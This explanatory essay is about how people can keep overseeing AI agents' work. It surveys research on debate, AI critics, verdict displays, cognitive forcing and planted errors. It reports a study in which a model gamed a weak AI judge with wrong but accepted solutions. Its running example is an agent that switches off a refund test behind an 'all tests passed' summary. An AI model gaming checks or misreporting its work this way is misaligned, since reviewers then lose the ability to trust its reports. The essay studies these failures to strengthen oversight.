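More than half of the 16-point gain could have come without any insight into the arguments, because people who merely doubted their first answer and guessed at random between the two options would have risen from 41.3% to 50%. Even after the debate, judges did only a little better than chance.

Training and different questions may partly explain why Khan and colleagues' judges did so much better. But those judges also had verified passages to weigh, while Carro and colleagues' participants had two confident accounts of a subject they knew little about. Confidence was also a better guide to accuracy in Khan and colleagues' earlier experiment. Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 94% of the time, while people in Carro and colleagues' experiments who rated their confidence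 at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time.

### How close is debate to Socratic questioning?

AI critics and debates partly address Socrates' complaint that a text cannot defend itself, because one system raises objections to a claim and, in a debate, another answers them. A claim that survives these objections has been tested in a way that the claims in a one-page summary are not.

But dialectic needs a defender who knows the truth, whereas researchers instruct debaters to persuade the judge whichever side they are on. A debater with the wrong answer is closer to the rhapsodes, who recited only to persuade. The judge also plays a smaller part than a pupil. Some of Khan and colleagues' judges could question the debaters after each round, but they were no more accurate than judges who just read a finished debate.

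A reviewer with AI help must still tell a good answer from a bad one, and people can't do that reliably. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI model. With some people the model always argued for the right answer, and with others it always argued for the wrong one. When people never learned whether their final answers were right, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right model 38%. When they got feedback after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%. Arguing for the right answer made the model more persuasive only when people were already very confident in their own answer.

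These conversations included no opponent, so a debate might have protected people better. But reviewers seldom get prompt feedback, so they resemble the group that didn't receive it. If people need firm views of their own to benefit from the truth, a reviewer who has lost the relevant knowledge is badly placed to judge an argument on the subject.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a different design that requires less of the judge. AI systems work together to reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. This is closer to Socrates' method of dividing a subject into kinds. In the payment example, the systems might reduce an argument about whether the release is safe to the question of whether one line of the log switches off a test.

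### Who checks the checker?

Suppose a reviewer cannot judge the agent's code and asks an AI critic. If the reviewer cannot judge the critique either, a second critic could assess the first, and a third could assess the second. However many critics there are, the reviewer still has to trust the last one. On this objection, a reviewer who depends on AI at every step contributes only formal approval.

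Longer chains have limits. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study of nested oversight, in which weaker systems oversee stronger ones in a series of steps. Debate had the highest success rate of the four methods tested, but all four succeeded less often as the system being overseen grew stronger.

An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how checking can go wrong when one AI checks another. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. The model came to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and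 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points).

In early trials, the judge favoured longer comments, so the critic's comments grew until it won almost every time. The researchers solved this with a 150-word limit. They could measure the judge's mistakes because they knew the answers to the problems. On work with no answer key, someone would have to notice independently that the judge was rewarding the wrong thing.

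The best reply to the objection is that a chain of AI checks can end in something a person can check directly. If an AI critic reports that line 4,812 of the log switches off the refund test, the reviewer can open the log at that line. The reviewer doesn't have to trust the critic or any other AI system that approved its work.

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026), AI agents ran X-ray experiments for more than 50 hours. An AI system then audited the full record of their messages to establish who had proposed, decided and corrected what. A proposed link between two events counted only if at least two of three AI verifiers accepted it. People then labelled samples for comparison, including 34 randomly chosen chains of events.

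Sampling lets a few people check a very large audit, but only if they can recognise the errors in the chains they read. It is also better at finding common errors than rare ones. If 5% of an audit's chains were wrong, a random sample of 34 would contain at least one error with probability 1 − 0.95³⁴, or about 83%. If 1% were wrong, the probability would be about 29%.

Human judges are not always more accurate than AI ones. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate often failed to make AI judges more accurate, but GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, far above that of the human judges. (The comparison is unfair to the people, because about half of them started with a false belief and these AI judges did not.) In the experiment on COVID-19 claims, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.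 A person at the end of the chain is useful mainly because they can make different mistakes from the AI systems before them, as Shi and colleagues found, and because they can consult the evidence. Both benefits are lost when reviewers approve whatever the last critic approves.

### Checking a cited passage and finding it

All of these methods assume that checking a problem is easier than finding it. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a bug in code, which is easier to verify than to find. Similarly, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 could take a long time by hand, but anyone told that the answer is 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. If checking is this much easier, a reviewer who has lost the skill of searching a log can still use what a critic finds in it.

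However, Saunders and colleagues warn that this doesn't hold for every task. An answer to how to solve climate change may raise complex economic questions, and checking it could be as hard as answering the original question. A genuine quotation can also be misleading. Khan and colleagues' program confirmed that a quotation was in the story, but not that it was representative. A reviewer may also find the right passage but fail to understand it or act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors. They revised their own ratings 21% of the time when the AI was wrong, only slightly more often than when it was right (17%).

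The most serious failure occurs when no critic flags a problem. If a critic warns that the agent switched off a test, the reviewer can check by opening the cited page, since one line in the log is enough to prove it. No single line can prove that nothing went wrong, so to check an all-clear, the reviewer would have to search the log themselves, which takes the skill that the critics were supposed to make unnecessary.

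Suppose that 10 of every 100 runs have a serious fault. A critic warns about 7 of these, and also raises a false alarm on 18 of the 90 sound runs. It stays silent on the other 75 runs, of which 3 are faulty. Silence is therefore good evidence, since it lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 4%. But a reviewer who approves every run without a warning will miss 3 faults in 10, however well they check the warnings. (All of these figures are invented.)

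The AI critics in Saunders and colleagues' experiment could point out omissions, but they had the original text. A critic that has only the agent's summary cannot compare it with the log. Even with the full source, a critique may leave out a flaw that the model could have detected. When Saunders and colleagues used a model to choose the better of two summaries, its yes-or-no ratings of whether each had flaws were a better guide than its written critiques. They found no sign that this gap was closing in larger models.

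If every critic overlooks the switched-off refund test, the reviewer has no passage to open or argument to judge. The reviewer could still catch the fault by asking whether the test ran, but only if they know that payment software needs a refund test.

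## Which ways of using summaries keep reviewers able to check?

A reviewer may know that payment software needs a refund test and still fail to notice that it is missing, because the log is hard to reach or because nothing prompts them to open it. Organisations can change what reviewers see, when they see it, and how much work they do without AI. Researchers have tested some of these measures, but others are only proposals.

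### Evidence without a verdict

An AI assistant can give a reviewer its conclusion, or only the material behind it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared the two at Google DeepMind. People recruited online judged whether single sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and given a verdict with a confidence level. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. The researchers then focused on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, and it was right on only 60.5% of those.

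About 70 people worked under each of ten conditions, one without help and nine with different parts of the AI's output.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

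(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row: (0.698 − 0.605 × 0.86) / 0.395 ≈ 0.45.)

Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right but cut the catch rate by about 16 points, much as suggested answers did in Shi and colleagues' comparison. People followed wrong verdicts despite an on-screen warning that the AI could be misleading and a bonus for accuracy.

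The harm from verdicts is better established than the benefit of quotations. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with the same baseline, and the result for quotations had a p-value of 0.023. If the nine comparisons were independent and no help had any effect, at least one would have a p-value this low by chance about 19% of the time (1 − 0.977⁹). In a later round, when the same pool of people had more practice, quotations made no clear difference, and showing everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. A display that helps new reviewers may therefore not help experienced ones.

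If an AI selects log lines for Tom, who reviews the payment software, it may also leave out the one that matters. Jain and colleagues' participants could search the web for what the AI had missed, and Tom would similarly need to be able to search the whole log.

The researchers also tried letting the AI's verdict stand wherever it was confident and using people's majority vote on the other 280 sentences. When people had quotations to help them, this raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, better than the AI alone. But only about 111 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were in those 280 sentences. The rest, more than half, were in sentences that no person would check.

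### What readers see first

Even when readers get both a summary and its source, the order matters. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to consider buying four Amazon products for a friend. Some participants rated each product after reading its description, again after reading an AI summary of customer reviews, and again after reading four of the reviews. Others saw the reviews before the summary. Each summary had a favourable and an unfavourable version, so some summaries agreed with the reviews and others contradicted them.

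A summary that came before the reviews moved people's opinions towards its own view by about 0.89 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.39 points for one that came after, according to the researchers' model. The reviews had about the same effect whether they came first or second, and when the summary and reviews conflicted, people leaned towards the reviews.

The source can correct a first impression, but only for people who read it. The experimenters put the reviews on the screen, whereas Tom has to open the log himself. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people who saw an AI summary among their search results were less likely to click on links.

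Many participants also misjudged which source had swayed them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summary even though the summary had moved their rating further. They made the opposite mistake in about 5% of cases. A source can be helpful without being influential, since someone may value reviews for confirming an opinion they got from the summary. Still, a company shouldn't rely on reviewers to notice when a summary has influenced them. Showing them part of the log before the summary is safer.

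### Answering before the AI does

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its answer. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an influential test of the idea, published in 2021 by Zana Buçinca, then a doctoral student at Harvard, and her colleagues. About 200 people looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. A simulated AI, which was right three-quarters of the time, suggested replacements. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds, or first make their own choice, which they could then revise.

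When the AI was wrong, people without any AI help identified the right ingredient to remove 49% of the time. That fell to 8% with immediate suggestions and to 27% when people were forced to think, so forcing recovered a little under half of the 41-point drop. The three ways of forcing people to think did not differ clearly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works best. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, forcing made no difference to accuracy.

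People also found the forcing designs more complex than immediate suggestions, and they handled wrong suggestions best with the designs they liked and trusted least. On the full task, which included choosing a good replacement, forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy demanding thinking. Louise David and colleagues analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks, according to Communications of the ACM. If reviewers can click past a forced step, many will probably do so on a busy day.

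### Questions about the agent's plan

In newer designs, people answer questions about an AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error. Before giving their final judgement, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in a step of the plan, and a second had to say what would happen if an important step changed or failed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

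People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty plans least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted them most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed clearly from the control group, so the experiment doesn't show that either question is better than no question.

In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than the control group, the opposite of the unadjusted result. But this analysis also reversed the difference between tasks with and without errors, so it may contain a coding mistake. The questions did not significantly increase mental load. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, although it had the worst results in the unadjusted comparison.

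A question about one step in a plan is also unlikely to reveal that another step is missing, which was the fault in one of the three plans. Similarly, a question about one of the tests that ran in the payment software would be unlikely to reveal that another test was missing.

People can also do this thinking before the AI starts. Those who planned a writing task with Kewenig and colleagues' on-screen controls showed some evidence of remembering the topics better three days later. They also found the work more demanding and the AI less helpful, so a company that chose tools by user ratings might reject these controls. Before the agent begins work, Tom could list the evidence a safe release requires.

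### Safeguards for police reports

Police officers who use AI to write their reports also have to review its work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, the most ambitious system drafts a report from body-camera recordings without the officer's direct involvement. Unlike Tom, the officer who reviews the draft was present at the events.

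Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, tested two safeguards with 432 people. Participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-written report that was either accurate or contained false information. One safeguard was to actively look for errors in the report, and the other was to watch the body-camera footage. Besides distorting memory, the false information influenced how people perceived the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

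The journal abstract calls the safeguards "largely effective" at reducing these effects, while Spearing and colleagues claim only "partial protection" in their conference abstract. The more cautious wording is the better basis for a workplace rule.

Watching the footage is equivalent to opening the log. Looking for errors in the report takes less effort, but it depends on having something to compare the report with, and these participants had read an accurate account the day before. If Tom looked for errors in the agent's one-page summary without having read the log, he might notice a contradiction, but he couldn't know that a test was missing.

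### Planted errors

Airport security systems can insert fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage to check whether screeners notice them. Mitchell and colleagues propose a similar test for people who oversee AI agents. Employers would plant known errors in an agent's output and give reviewers who missed them a break, a different task or retraining.

Planted errors make it possible to measure a reviewer's catch rate at work, because otherwise nobody knows how many errors the reviewer missed. But a precise measurement takes many planted errors. If Tom catches 12 out of 20 (an invented result), his measured catch rate is 60%, but his true rate could plausibly be from about 39% to 78%. A score based on 20 errors can reveal a reviewer who misses almost everything, but not a gradual decline from 65% to 55%.

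Some indirect evidence suggests that planted errors would also make people more careful. In the cockpit simulations, people caught more failures when the automation's reliability kept changing, and planted errors would make an agent look less reliable. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed more hidden defects after seeing how their earlier code had performed, although practice may also have helped. This suggests that employers should tell reviewers promptly what they missed. Mitchell and colleagues have not tested planted errors in ordinary review work.

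If the only errors a company plants are switched-off tests, its reviewers may become excellent at finding those but no better at finding anything else. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring of this kind is workplace surveillance, which employers could use to judge performance, and that a measure can become less reliable once people aim for a good score. Planted errors also belong only in copies of the code that cannot go live.

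### Practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that employers rotate people between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. They don't test either measure.

The evidence for unaided work is indirect. The pilots in the 1971 study lost mental skills after four months without flying. Some practice therefore seems necessary, but the study doesn't show how much. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, people's unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. Practice is a likely cause, but they did some of that practice with AI help, and the weaker participants may have dropped out.

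Kewenig and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who had to come up with ideas before consulting a language model did no better at first but gained the most on a later task without it. This supports working alone first, at least for people who are still learning. None of these studies followed professional reviewers for months to compare those who regularly worked unaided with those who did not.

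Reviewers also have to practise the specific skills their job requires. The pilots Casner and colleagues studied could still fly by hand but had trouble navigating without the flight computer, a skill none of them practised. A reviewer who spends one day a month writing code may stay good at programming but get worse at reading logs.

Rotation has the least support. The closest evidence is again the cockpit simulation, but there the automation's reliability alternated while the people kept doing the same job. Rotation may reduce fatigue, but a reviewer who moves to a different system every few weeks may never learn what a normal log looks like.

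The evidence for testing people without AI is stronger, because such tests have revealed losses that were hidden while people worked with AI, as with the students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot. A company could give reviewers old logs with known faults, without summaries, and see which faults they find. This would only measure skill, so a reviewer who did badly would still need practice. The test could also help the company decide whether a reviewer still benefits from AI-selected quotations.

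### A review of the payment log

Suppose Tom's company adopts a new routine, and the agent's log for one night has 400 pages.

1. Before the agent starts, Tom lists what the release has to show. His list includes "Did every test run?" and "Do refunds reduce the customer's balance?"
2. In the morning, he reads 20 randomly chosen pages of the log and searches the rest for every change to a test.
3. He records a judgement (approve, reject or "can't tell yet"), with his reasons and his confidence.
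4. Only then does he open the summary. Each claim links to the log lines that support it, and there is no overall verdict. Beside "All tests passed", he finds a link to the test results and compares the number of tests that ran with the number that should have run.
5. He makes his final decision and notes what changed his mind.
6. From time to time, the run is a copy with a planted fault. Tom learns the same day whether he caught it.

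If the switched-off test appears on only one of the 400 pages, Tom's 20 random pages have a 5% chance of including it. The random pages are useful mainly because they give him his own impression of how the night went and keep him in practice. The targeted search is much more likely to find the entry, but only if he knows what such a change looks like in a log. If both miss it, the number of tests can still reveal it in the fourth step.

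Each step has some support, but none of these studies tested the whole routine. Recording a judgement first is a form of cognitive forcing, which recovered less than half of the loss in Buçinca's experiment. Jain and colleagues' results support leaving out the verdict, and Wang and colleagues' results support putting the summary after the log. Unlike the people in the car-crash experiment, Tom can also check his memory against the judgement he wrote before reading the agent's version.

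Socrates said that writing can only remind people who already know its subject. Tom's own notes meet this rule because he wrote them after reading the pages they describe. The agent's summary meets it only for the parts of the log he has read. The summary of the rest is still testimony, although the links let him check its claims himself. The rule also applies to the first step, because Tom can list the right questions only if he already understands payment software.

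The routine takes much longer than reading a summary. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, every kind of AI help slowed people down, and quotations were among the slower kinds. In an invented example, Tom needs 45 minutes for the full routine and 5 minutes to read a summary and approve the code. Over 100 runs, with five planted ones added, the routine would take about 70 extra hours. If 10 of the 100 real runs are faulty and the routine raises the number he catches from 2 to 6, each additional fault caught takes nearly 18 hours. That may be worthwhile for software that handles customers' money, but it is far too long for a change to the colour of a button.

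A company therefore has to decide which runs get the full routine. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes a way to do this for submarine crews who monitor alerts about cyberattacks. When a crew member is busy, the AI handles more alerts and the crew member checks only the riskiest step of the most important alerts. In quiet periods, the crew member audits more of the AI's reasoning in full, which the researchers expect to preserve skill. The system also records everything the AI handled alone and periodically forces a human review.

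Conklin and colleagues haven't tested the design, but Tom's company could borrow from it by using the full routine for every payment release and for a random selection of other runs. It should not choose those other runs by the AI's confidence alone, because more than half of the errors in Jain and colleagues' data were in sentences where the AI's confidence was high.
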